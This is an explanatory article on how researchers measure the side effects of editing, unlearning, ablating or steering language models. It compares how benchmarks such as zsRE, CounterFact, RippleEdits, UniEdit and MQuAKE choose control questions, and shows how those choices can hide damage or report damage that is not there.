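# What counts as unrelated when measuring the side effects of changing a language model

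## What is an off-target effect, and why does measuring one need unrelated inputs?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Its knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters, so researchers can't simply look up an entry and correct it. Instead, they have developed ways to change one aspect of a trained model without retraining it. Any such change is an intervention, and its target is the fact, topic or behaviour that the researchers want to change.

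An off-target effect, or side effect, is a change in the model's behaviour that the intervention should not have caused. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers amplified a pattern inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to discussions of gender bias. The model's score on a test of gender bias rose by 10%, which was roughly the effect they were looking for, but its score for age bias rose by 13%. They could see the second change because the test also had questions about age.

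Measuring side effects therefore requires a second set of inputs, called the control set, on which the model should behave as it did before. Specificity, also called locality in papers on editing, is how much the model's behaviour on the control set stays the same.

### Four kinds of intervention

Editing changes a single fact. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain), and the edit replaces the object, in this case with Inter Miami. The example comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark. Some editing methods store the new fact by rewriting a small part of the model's parameters, and others keep it in an external memory that the system consults when a question requires it.

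Unlearning removes knowledge from a model. Researchers mark some of the training data as the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as though it had never seen the forget set. Training again from scratch on the retain set alone would achieve this. In practice, people often use both terms more loosely, for sets of questions about the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep.

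Ablation switches off part of a network, usually to find out what that part does. Zero ablation sets the part's activations (the numbers it passes on while the model runs) to zero, and mean ablation replaces them with their average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads, components that carry information between words, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on grade-school maths problems by about 41% and on general tasks by about 1%. The general-task figure is needed to interpret the maths figure, because a model that had simply broken would also fail at maths.

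Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during use, without changing its parameters. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write it as h′ = h + α·n·v, where h is the activation at one layer, v is a direction of length one that represents a behaviour such as concision, α sets the strength, and n is a scaling factor for the layer. They find v by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it.

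### Why a sample has to stand for everything else

Let f be the original model and f\* the changed model. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) requires that f\*(x) = f(x) for every input x outside the scope of the edit. Locality is then the expected rate of agreement between f\* and f over those inputs.

Nobody can compute that number because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the space of possible inputs is enormous and perhaps infinite. Researchers instead fix a range of inputs in advance and measure agreement on those. Unlearning has the same problem. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe that the forget set is finite, while the knowledge to be kept "cannot be enumerated" because it is every fact outside the forget set.

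Unlearning also requires someone to choose the unrelated inputs, even though its retain set is in principle a definite set of documents. The people doing the unlearning often cannot get those documents. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lists storage, privacy and access as the obstacles, and builds a substitute from texts close in meaning to the forget set and general, Wikipedia-style text. Someone who had every document would still have to decide which questions to ask about them.

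Researchers choose the test questions themselves because there is no complete list of questions to sample from, and because a random question would almost never come near the target. A thousand random questions might include nothing about Messi, or even about football clubs, and so miss a change that garbled every other fact about him. The measured side effects therefore depend partly on which questions the researchers choose.

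### Consequences, neighbours and distant inputs

Suppose someone edits a language model to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. Rewordings of the question about his team are part of the target. All other inputs fall into three classes.

Some other facts are consequences of the target and ought to change with it. Messi now plays in a different league, and Cohen and colleagues note that his country of residence may change too. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) gives the example of an edit to who is president of the United States, after which the answers about the president's spouse and the vice president should also change.

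Neighbours are inputs that resemble the target in topic, entity, relation or wording, but the model's answers to them should stay the same. If the target is Messi's club, his nationality is a neighbour because it concerns the same person, and another player's club is a neighbour because it involves the same relation. An input can also be a neighbour because of its wording alone. Peleg and colleagues make models forget the Challenger disaster. They pair a question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart with one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

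Distant inputs have no evident connection to the target. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) checks an edit about who leads Mexico with a question about the capital of France. That question is distant enough for the Mexico edit, but less obviously so for the Messi edit, because the answer, Paris, is part of the name of the club he has just left.

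These distinctions predate most of the benchmarks. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define the scope of an edit as all the inputs whose true answer it affects, including those about facts that follow logically from it. They divide inputs outside the scope into easy ones, which they sample at random, and hard ones, which look as if they belong inside it. If an edit changes the class of one warship, USS Lawrence, a question about the class of another, USS Sumner, is a hard input. They concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous".

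The Messi case is already ambiguous. A footballer very likely lives in the country where he plays, but this isn't logically necessary. Whether a change in where Messi lives is a consequence of the edit also depends on the new club. If the edit had moved him from Paris to Marseille, he would have stayed in the same country and league, and both facts would have been neighbours. A single list of control questions about Messi therefore cannot be right for both transfers.

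Some definitions in the literature exclude the consequences of an edit from its scope. Wang and colleagues define the scope as the different wordings of one subject and one relation, so their locality condition, read literally, forbids any change to Messi's league. But the same survey also defines portability, which rewards such changes, so an editor cannot satisfy both measures on the same question. Under portability, an edit to who is president should also change the answer about the president's party.

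The line between a change's consequences and its side effects is even less clear outside model editing. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so a clean removal would have to take those pieces too. Whether losing basic virology then counts as a consequence of forgetting bioweapons or as a side effect to avoid depends on how much risk one accepts. With steering, there may be no logical implication to determine which changes are related. Ong and colleagues count every change outside the steered behaviour as a side effect, but a model that explains things in more depth will tend to be less concise, and it is hard to call that harm.

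### False damage and hidden damage

Two constructed examples show what happens when a control set mixes these classes and nobody records which question belongs to which. In both, the score is the share of control questions that the model answers the same way as before the change.

In the first constructed example, a researcher edits Messi's team and tests the model on 100 control questions. Twenty of them ask about consequences of the edit, such as his league, home stadium and coach. Editor A gives the correct new answer to all 20 and leaves the other 80 unchanged. It scores only 80%, despite doing no harm, because the test counts every changed answer as a side effect. Editor B changes only the answer about the team, so the model now places Messi at Inter Miami and in the French league, and it scores 100%. Editor C updates none of the consequences and ruins the answers to 10 of the 80 genuine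 controls, but it scores 90%, which is higher than A.

This error is false damage, meaning that the score shows harm where there is none. Its cause is contamination, which here means that the control set includes items the intervention should have changed. If a fraction c of the control items are consequences of the intervention, an editor that makes no mistakes scores 1 − c, and an editor can score higher only by failing to update some of those items.

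Real editing methods cause many changes of both kinds. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the facts around each edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. Across five editing methods on the model GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the first group changed correctly, and 64.7% of the second group changed when they should not have. If the two groups had been pooled into one control set, good and bad changes would both have lowered the score, and the total would not have shown how much of each there was.

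Some researchers guard against contamination when they write the questions. The instructions in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) call for control questions about the geography, currency or history of the same country as the edited fact. They exclude questions about presidents and prime ministers, because another edit in the same batch may well have changed the answer.

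The second constructed example has no contamination. The control set holds 90 distant inputs and 10 neighbours, and all 100 answers should stay the same. After the edit, the model keeps its answers on all 90 distant inputs but on only 5 of the 10 neighbours. Its score of 95% looks like a clean result, even though the edit changed half of the tested answers near the target.

A specificity score can hide damage, depending on the mix of inputs in the test set. Suppose a model fails on half of the neighbours and none of the distant inputs. If neighbours make up a fraction p of the set, the score is 1 − p/2. The same model therefore scores 50% on neighbours only, 75% on equal numbers of neighbours and distant inputs, and 100% on distant inputs only. A specificity of 95% means little unless the reader knows what proportion of the test inputs were neighbours.

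Something similar happens in unlearning. According to Rinberg and colleagues, researchers usually take the retain questions from a generic benchmark such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and don't test topics that fall between the target and the exam. Earlier work had tested eight unlearning methods on MMLU and reported minimal loss. When Rinberg and colleagues tested the same methods at graded distances from the unlearned topics, all eight lost accuracy, with the largest losses near the target.

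The two errors push the score in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the score alone which one has occurred. With a control set of 100 inputs, a score of 90% could come from a faultless editor if 10 of the inputs are consequences of the edit, or from an editor that damaged 10 real neighbours.

### Noise is a different problem

Both errors come from the kinds of question in the control set, whereas noise comes from chance in which questions the researcher draws and which words the model produces. Anthropic's researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, and their curves fluctuated most visibly around a steering strength of zero, where they were adding almost nothing to the model.

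More data reduces noise but does not reduce the other two errors. In the second constructed example, the 95% result has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the 100 questions are a random draw from a large pool with the same mix. With 10,000 questions from that pool, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, but the result is still a misleading 95%. The result for the ten neighbours alone has a standard error of nearly 16 points, so the test is least precise on the part of the set where the damage occurs.

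Comparing a deliberate change with random ones is a good way to check for noise. When Ong and colleagues steered their models in random directions, scores on a four-point scale moved by only about 0.007, whereas the median side effect that passed their significance test was 0.20 to 0.25. In the Llama ablation experiment, removing five random attention heads lowered the maths score by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large, while removing the five chosen heads lowered it by 41%. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ablate a random set of components, matched in number and type to the set under study, but for a slightly different reason. Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity, and they want to subtract that general loss.

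Such comparisons can show that the intervention caused a real change, but not that the change was unwanted. Even if steering or editing alters the answer to a control question in a hundred trials out of a hundred, which rules out noise, someone still has to decide whether that answer should have stayed the same.

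## How do editing benchmarks choose the facts that should stay the same?

An editing benchmark pairs thousands of edits with control questions. That is too many to write by hand, so a program has to choose the questions by a rule. The rules differ in what a control question may share with the edit: nothing in particular, a similar meaning, the same relation and answer, or the same subject. Papers tend to report the result as specificity or locality, whichever rule the benchmark uses.

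### Questions drawn at random

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) adopted it for editing and set the strictest possible standard, which is that every prediction except the edited one should stay the same.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) added the control questions in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. They paired each edit with one question drawn independently of it, reasoning that this question was "very likely" to be unrelated. The question came from whichever dataset the model had learned to answer questions from, zsRE or Natural Questions.

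In one zsRE record, the edit sets the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service to 1958. The control question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended. Both answers are dates, but the two have nothing else in common.

Questions like this rarely reveal any damage. When Mitchell and colleagues edited T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, all four editing methods lowered accuracy on the control questions by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest the edits may also have further trained the model to answer questions, which could have offset any harm.

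*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found much the same with another model, GPT-2 XL. The model answered 24.2% of the control questions correctly before editing, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing by seven methods. The paper concluded that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because the questions come from a huge range of facts and an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects. The scoring also misses some changes, because GPT-2 XL already gets about three-quarters of the questions wrong and swapping one wrong answer for another does not lower its accuracy.

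Measuring accuracy on random questions would miss a side effect in one of Mitchell and colleagues' own examples. They edited a small model to output Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, and it then gave his name for the vice president too. A random sample of questions would almost never include one about the vice president of Mexico. Even if it did, accuracy would not fall, because the model's earlier answer was also wrong.

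zsRE remains in use. *MetaKE* (2026) calls it particularly suitable for testing whether an edit stays confined to the intended fact. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that random questions can detect severe damage. In a later test with ten edits at once, one editing method changed 35% of a model's answers to random questions.

### Questions that look similar

That later test comes from the 2022 paper in which Mitchell and colleagues introduced SERAC, an editor that keeps new facts in an external memory. To choose hard control questions, they used a small language model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. They then ranked the questions by similarity to the edited one, skipped the 50 closest because some may be rewordings of the edit, and drew at random from the next 50. The question about USS Sumner, for the edit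 to USS Lawrence, is one of these hard questions.

The harder questions roughly doubled the measured damage from fine-tuning, which here means training the model briefly on the new facts. After ten edits to the model T5-large, fine-tuning changed 5.4% of the answers to random questions and 10.9% of the answers to questions similar to the edited ones. For SERAC, the figure rose from 0.9% to 2.8%. The two SERAC figures are less directly comparable, because SERAC itself learns from examples and was trained on a different set for each test.

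However, similarity is a poor guide to whether an answer should stay the same. Skipping the 50 questions closest to the edited one removes rewordings of it, but it also removes the closest questions whose answers should stay the same. And if the edit should change the answer to the question ranked 60th, that question is still included.

In the same paper's fact-checking test, one of the similar statements used as a control is clearly a consequence of the edit. The test takes its hard controls from the labels of an existing dataset, without ranking them by similarity. One edit gives the model the information that only 7 of the 16 teams in the AFC, a conference of American football teams, reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, which is fewer than half. The control is the claim that fewer than half did so between 1995 and 2017. Shortening the period cannot add teams, so the control follows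 from the edit, yet the test requires the model's verdict on it to stay the same.

SERAC has a component that decides whether an input falls within the scope of a stored edit. In the fact-checking test, this component classified 99.3% of the easy controls and 70.6% of the hard ones correctly. If many hard controls are like the Super Bowl claim, some of the errors on them come from contamination in the test rather than faults in the editor.

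### Other subjects with the same answer

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact so that the control questions would fall where they expected damage. They construct each record in four steps:

1. Take a true fact triple, such as (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara).
2. Choose a false new object of the same kind, in this case Glasgow.
3. Search Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, for other subjects with the same relation and the original object. For Gazi University, these are other organisations with headquarters in Ankara.
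4. Insert those subjects into ready-made sentences and sample ten of them. The results are the neighbourhood prompts, such as "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in".

All of these organisations should stay in Ankara when an edit moves the university to Glasgow. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because they expected the model to represent them much like the edited subject, so that a change to one would more easily affect the others.

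The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model still finds the old object more probable than the new one:

NS = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[P(o_old | pᵢ) > P(o_new | pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is one of N neighbourhood prompts, P is the probability the edited model assigns, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The prompt about the Turkish Historical Society passes if Ankara remains more probable than Glasgow, even if a third city is now more probable than both.

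Methods that looked harmless on zsRE did badly on CounterFact. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered the zsRE score only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but it lowered CounterFact's neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. MEND, the editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, lowered the zsRE score by 0.1 points and the neighbourhood score by about 40. The choice of control questions probably explains much of this gap, but not necessarily all, because the two scores measure different things and CounterFact's edits are false statements to which the model assigns low probability, whereas zsRE's are true.

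CounterFact's rule has two gaps. First, the neighbourhood prompts are never about the edited subject, so they cannot test whether the model still correctly states when Gazi University opened. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made the same prompts harder by stating the edit before each one, but they are still about other subjects.

Second, the search does not exclude subjects whose answers depend on the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France, after which the Colosseum should be in France too. But the Colosseum has the same relation (country) and original object (Italy) as Rome, so CounterFact's search could select the Colosseum as a subject that must stay in Italy.

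### Other facts about the same subject

Cohen and colleagues designed RippleEdits to test both what should change after an edit and what should not. It has six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Tests for | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Change | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
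| Compositionality I | Change | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Change | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Change | The siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Preservation | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

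Only the last two criteria supply control questions. To generate the questions for relation specificity, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations and listed, for each one, the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother" includes sibling, aunt and uncle. A program then collects every fact about the edited subject whose relation is among the 54 but not on the edited relation's list, and these facts should stay the same.

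The lists exclude many consequences that a random or similarity-based rule would let in, but writing them takes judgement. Cohen and colleagues give conflicting examples. They state in their definition of relation specificity that adding a sibling should not change Prince's mother. But under one of their hand-written rules, a person has the same mother as their sibling, so the mother of Carminowe, the added sibling, would become Prince's mother too. Either answer is defensible, since half-siblings can have different mothers.

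RippleEdits includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, so an editing method with no side effects would score 100% on relation specificity. On GPT-2 XL, the three methods it tested each averaged between 34% and 39% over three sets of edits. One of them, ROME (by Meng and colleagues), rewrites a single weight matrix in a middle layer. It scored 55.4% on recently added facts, 38.9% on random ones and 18.5% on facts about popular subjects. The preservation scores are harder to interpret because there is only about one preservation question for every two edits. ROME scored 9.9% on the random facts and 100% on the other two sets.

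RippleEdits doesn't test inputs that are distant from the edit. Cohen and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. They add that it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

### Any fact that does not contain the edit

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that needs no hand-written lists. The benchmark has about 311,000 edits drawn from Wikidata, each with one question whose answer should change and one whose answer should not. Each question is based on a chain of up to four fact triples. The answer should change if the chain contains the whole edited triple, and stay the same if it contains only part of that triple or none of it.

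To build a control question, a program picks one of four starting points at random: the edit's subject, its relation, its object, or an entity with no connection to the edit. It then picks a triple that contains the starting point, and picks again if it gets the edited triple. It may add adjoining triples to form a chain, but never the edited one. A language model turns the result into a sentence with a blank at the end.

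Chen and colleagues sort the controls by which parts of the edited triple they share.

| Shared with the edit | Category | Sample edit | Sample control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Completely unrelated | The formula that defines a graded Lie algebra, a mathematical structure | The width of an artwork from 1635 |
| Subject | Subject specificity | The posthumous name of Dou Rong, a Chinese minister | Dou Rong's sibling |
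| Relation | Relation specificity | The dedicatee of a poetry collection, Friedrich Nietzsche | The dedicatee of a Japanese shrine, Toyotama-hime |
| Object | Object specificity | The cause of the Neodani Fault, the 1891 Nōbi earthquake | The coordinates of that earthquake |
| Subject and relation | 1-N forgotten | The discoverer of the transitional B cell, David Allman | The cell type that Michael Cancro discovered, which is also the transitional B cell |

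Facts in a sixth category share the edit's relation and object. For the last edit in the table, one such control would be the fact that Allman discovered another cell type. Chains can also combine categories or take several steps. For an edit to a telescope's diameter, one control fact is which asteroid astronomers discovered at the complex where the telescope stands.

RippleEdits uses "relation specificity" for facts with the same subject and a different relation. UniEdit calls this "subject specificity" and uses "relation specificity" for facts with the same relation and a different subject. Chen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks in UniEdit lists RippleEdits as testing relation specificity but not subject specificity, which is backwards under UniEdit's definitions.

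CounterFact's controls share the edited fact's old object, while UniEdit's share its new one.

The table below gives the locality scores, in percent, for three models. An unedited model scores 100.

| Editor | How it works | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains one layer on the new fact | 89.7 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| ROME | Rewrites one weight matrix | 96.8 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
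| AlphaEdit | Refines ROME to protect stored knowledge | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| T-Patcher | Adds neurons to the last layer | 97.3 | 93.2 | 83.3 |
| GRACE | Looks up stored edits by the model's internal state | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | Looks up stored edits by the meaning of the question | 88.1 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| IKE | Puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt | 83.4 | 84.3 | 80.8 |

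GRACE's near-perfect locality scores show little more than that its edits don't spread. On the questions whose answers should change, GPT-2 XL scored 28.0% both before and after GRACE edited it. SERAC and IKE did best on those questions, scoring 76% to 90%, but they also had the lowest locality for most models. Some of that lost locality is real damage, since IKE sometimes made the model repeat parts of its instructions when answering control questions.

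Chen and colleagues show the results by category only in a chart, but they report that multi-step controls were no harder than single-step ones and that editors sometimes did better on them. They think a longer sentence makes the overlap with the edit less prominent. They also report that controls with both object and relation overlap were harder than those with object overlap alone.

All of these scores depend on the rule being right about which facts should stay the same. But UniEdit's rule can give opposite results for the same question, depending on which triples the program used to build it. For the edit (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami), the database might also have a separate triple for the league in which Messi plays. That triple shares only its subject with the edit, so the rule requires the answer to stay the same. But his league depends on his team, so the answer should change. The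 program can also build the same question from a chain of two triples, the edited one and (Inter Miami, league, Major League Soccer). Because that chain contains the edit, the rule then requires the answer to change.

A fact can contain the same three parts as the edited triple in a different order. If the edit is (Prince, sibling, Carminowe), then (Carminowe, sibling, Prince) must also be true. UniEdit's program excludes only the edited triple, so it could pick the reversed one as a control.

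UniEdit limits this problem by using true facts for its edits. If the model already gives the correct league, an edit that teaches it the correct club is consistent with that answer. The contamination matters when the model was wrong about both the club and the league. That may be common, because the unedited models scored only 30% to 44% on the edited facts.

### The same editor on four benchmarks

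These choices can make the same editor look very different on the same model. When ROME edited GPT-2 XL, accuracy on zsRE's control questions was 24.2% before and after. CounterFact's neighbourhood score fell slightly, from 78.1% to 75.4%. On UniEdit, ROME scored 96.8% for locality. On RippleEdits, the edited model still correctly answered only 37.6% of the relation-specificity questions it had answered correctly before. A paper could cite any of these figures as ROME's specificity.

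The edits and the scoring must contribute to the differences too, along with the choice of control facts. UniEdit also tests other facts about the edited subject, which should make up roughly a quarter of its controls. If ROME had kept only 37.6% of those answers, its locality score could not have been higher than about 84%, but it was. RippleEdits checks for the right answer in up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of generated text, whereas UniEdit only requires each token of the answer to be among the model's five most probable predictions.

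The table below sets out what each benchmark counts as unrelated.

| Benchmark | A fact counts as unrelated if | Sample edit | Sample control | What keeps consequences out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | It comes from a random draw | The year the Panzer 58 entered service | When the Wave Hill walk-off ended | Chance |
| SERAC's hard questions | Its question ranks 51st to 100th in similarity to the edited one | The class of USS Lawrence | The class of USS Sumner | Skipping the 50 closest questions, which mainly removes rewordings |
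| CounterFact | It has a different subject but the same relation and old object | Gazi University moves from Ankara to Glasgow | The Turkish Historical Society is in Ankara | Only the change of subject |
| RippleEdits | It has the same subject and a relation that does not depend on the edited one, or it is another correct answer to the edited question | Prince gains a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe | Prince's mother; his sibling Tyka Nelson | Hand-written lists for 54 relations |
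| UniEdit | Its chain of triples does not contain the whole edited triple | Dou Rong's posthumous name | Dou Rong's sibling | Only the exclusion of the edited triple |

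## When have editing tests hidden damage or reported damage that was not there?

Several research teams have re-tested known editing methods with new control questions and found damage that the older questions had not detected. Others have checked a benchmark's answers and found that it marked correct behaviour as wrong. Even when every control question is well chosen, a test can give a wrong result if its score compares the answers badly.

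### Neighbours after a mention of the edit

In 2023, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* introduced CounterFact+, which states the edit before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact tests the model on "The native language of Montesquieu is", while CounterFact+ tests it on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer to both prompts is still French.

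The idea came from failures the researchers had found by hand. They used ROME to edit a small model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The edited model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. They call such edits "loud facts".

The table shows neighbourhood scores, the percentage of prompts on which the old answer remained more probable than the new one. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

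| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, probably because a language model tends to repeat words it has just read. Edited models should therefore be compared with unedited models on the same prompts. On GPT-J, ROME lowered scores by about 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+. The drop grew from about 2 points to 23 for MEMIT, and from about 4 to 9 for fine-tuning. MEMIT therefore ranked best on CounterFact, but fine-tuning ranked best on CounterFact+.

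The researchers also introduced a second score, based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each prompt they computed

KL = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / P\*(w))

where P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives to w as the next token, P\*(w) is the edited model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A value of zero means the edit changed nothing. Unlike the neighbourhood score, this one registers changes to words other than the old and new answers. In the Louvre example, the edit also made "Vatican" more likely.

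KL divergence also helps with the problem of repeated words, because the original and edited models are given the same added sentence. On GPT-J, adding the sentence multiplied the divergence by about 1.6 for fine-tuning, 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT. The original CounterFact prompts therefore missed damage that appears when the edited subject is in the context. This is common in practice, since a text that mentions the Louvre usually goes on to mention other things.

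### A general exam after editing long texts

Some editors insert a whole passage of text into a model instead of a single fact triple. Researchers had tested the side effects of such edits with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, suspected that this exam was too blunt, and built three kinds of control for each edit:

- a Wikipedia passage on a related topic, which a search model retrieves and a program then checks for any pairing of entity and relation that also occurs in the edit;
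- a random Wikipedia passage from outside the 100 most relevant to the edit;
- a question about a single fact, from an existing editing benchmark, that does not involve the same entities.

They scored these controls by comparing the model's output before and after the edit, once for similarity of meaning and once for overlap of wording. The unedited model scores 100 on both by definition. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one of their two sets of edits.

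| Editor | MMLU accuracy (%) | Similarity of meaning | Overlap of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.06 | 100 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 63.98 | 81.98 | 55.73 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.84 | 83.44 | 59.25 |
| Fine-tuning, tuned for long texts | 63.71 | 80.38 | 48.52 |
| ROME | 63.26 | 79.60 | 45.47 |
| AdaLoRA, which trains small added modules | 63.06 | 77.20 | 36.62 |
| UnKE | 62.95 | 77.82 | 43.29 |
| AnyEdit | 62.89 | 79.24 | 43.33 |

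UnKE and AnyEdit are editors designed for long texts. AnyEdit had the largest loss on MMLU, 1.17 points, although the paper's text attributes that figure to ROME. On the controls built for the purpose, even the best editor lost 16.56 points of similarity. The best and worst editors differed by about 1 point on MMLU, 6 points in meaning and 23 points in wording.

On these edits, MMLU still ranked the editors in roughly the same order as the purpose-built controls, but on the other set of edits it did not. There, AnyEdit lost the most on MMLU, 1.62 points, yet kept the highest similarity of meaning, 86.24. The tuned fine-tuning method lost the least on MMLU but had the second-lowest similarity, so a researcher looking for the least harmful editor would have made nearly opposite choices from the two tests.

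Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, and accuracy stays the same if a model changes one right answer to wrong and one wrong answer to right. The similarity scores can overstate damage, because they fall even when the model expresses the same facts in different words. MMLU clearly missed changes in behaviour, but a 17-point loss in similarity doesn't mean the model lost 17% of its knowledge. Xiong and colleagues pool the three kinds of control in these results, so the figures don't show whether related passages changed more than random ones.

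### Other facts about a subject the model got wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much larger effects with HalluEditBench, the benchmark they introduced in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They collected questions that each model answered incorrectly, then used seven editors to correct the answers. Every control question is about the subject of the edit. For example, if the edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, a control question asks who the company's CEO is. The locality score is the percentage of control answers that stay the same.

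Five of the seven editors scored below 40% on both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Of the other two, FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached about 80% on Mistral, and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, reached about 60% on Llama-3. Results also varied by topic. On Llama-3, in-context editing kept nearly 80% of answers about places but only about 50% of answers about art.

By contrast, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used zsRE's randomly drawn questions as controls and described the side effects of single edits as minor.

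However, HalluEditBench may exaggerate the harm. It selects subjects on which the model has already made a mistake, so the model may have learned little about them, and its answers to the control questions may be guesses too. An edit can easily change a guess, and the score counts that change as damage even if the new answer is right. RippleEdits avoids this problem by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, but editing methods still did badly on its same-subject questions.

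The choice of subject cannot fully explain GRACE's results. GRACE scored below 40% here on Llama-3-8B, but 100% on UniEdit with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. UniEdit also includes questions about the edited subject, so differences in the two teams' settings or scoring probably explain part of the gap.

### Edits that changed each other's answers

The clearest case of false damage comes from *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark that tests whether an edit carries through to questions that take several steps to answer. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should also change. Each test case is a chain of two to four facts. Researchers usually apply the edits from many cases at once to test whether an editor can handle many changes.

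The correct answer to each case in the MQuAKE benchmark was worked out separately, without considering edits from other cases. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving the Indian actor Kamal Haasan. One case asks for the capital of the country where he is a citizen, and its edit makes him a citizen of the United States. Another case, with no edit of its own, asks for the continent of the country where he is a citizen, and its listed answer is Asia. Once the first case's edit is in place, the right answer is North America, but the benchmark marks it wrong.

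Two edited cases can also conflict. One edit changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another case credits William Shakespeare with creating Finnish, then asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. That city is Helsinki, so the listed answer is Shakespeare, but with both edits in place it should be Tolkien.

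In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found conflicts of this second kind in the standard subset of 3,000 cases. When all 3,000 are edited, edits from other cases make the listed answers to 998 of them wrong. Zhong and colleagues then counted both kinds at several editing levels. Their program flags a case if another case's edit changes any step that should have stayed the same. The percentages in the table are shares of the unedited or edited cases at each level.

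| Cases edited | Unedited cases flagged | Edited cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,013 of 2,900 (69%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| 1,000 | 1,772 of 2,000 (89%) | 265 of 1,000 (27%) |
| 2,000 | 910 of 1,000 (91%) | 619 of 2,000 (31%) |
| 3,000 | None left to flag | 998 of 3,000 (33%) |

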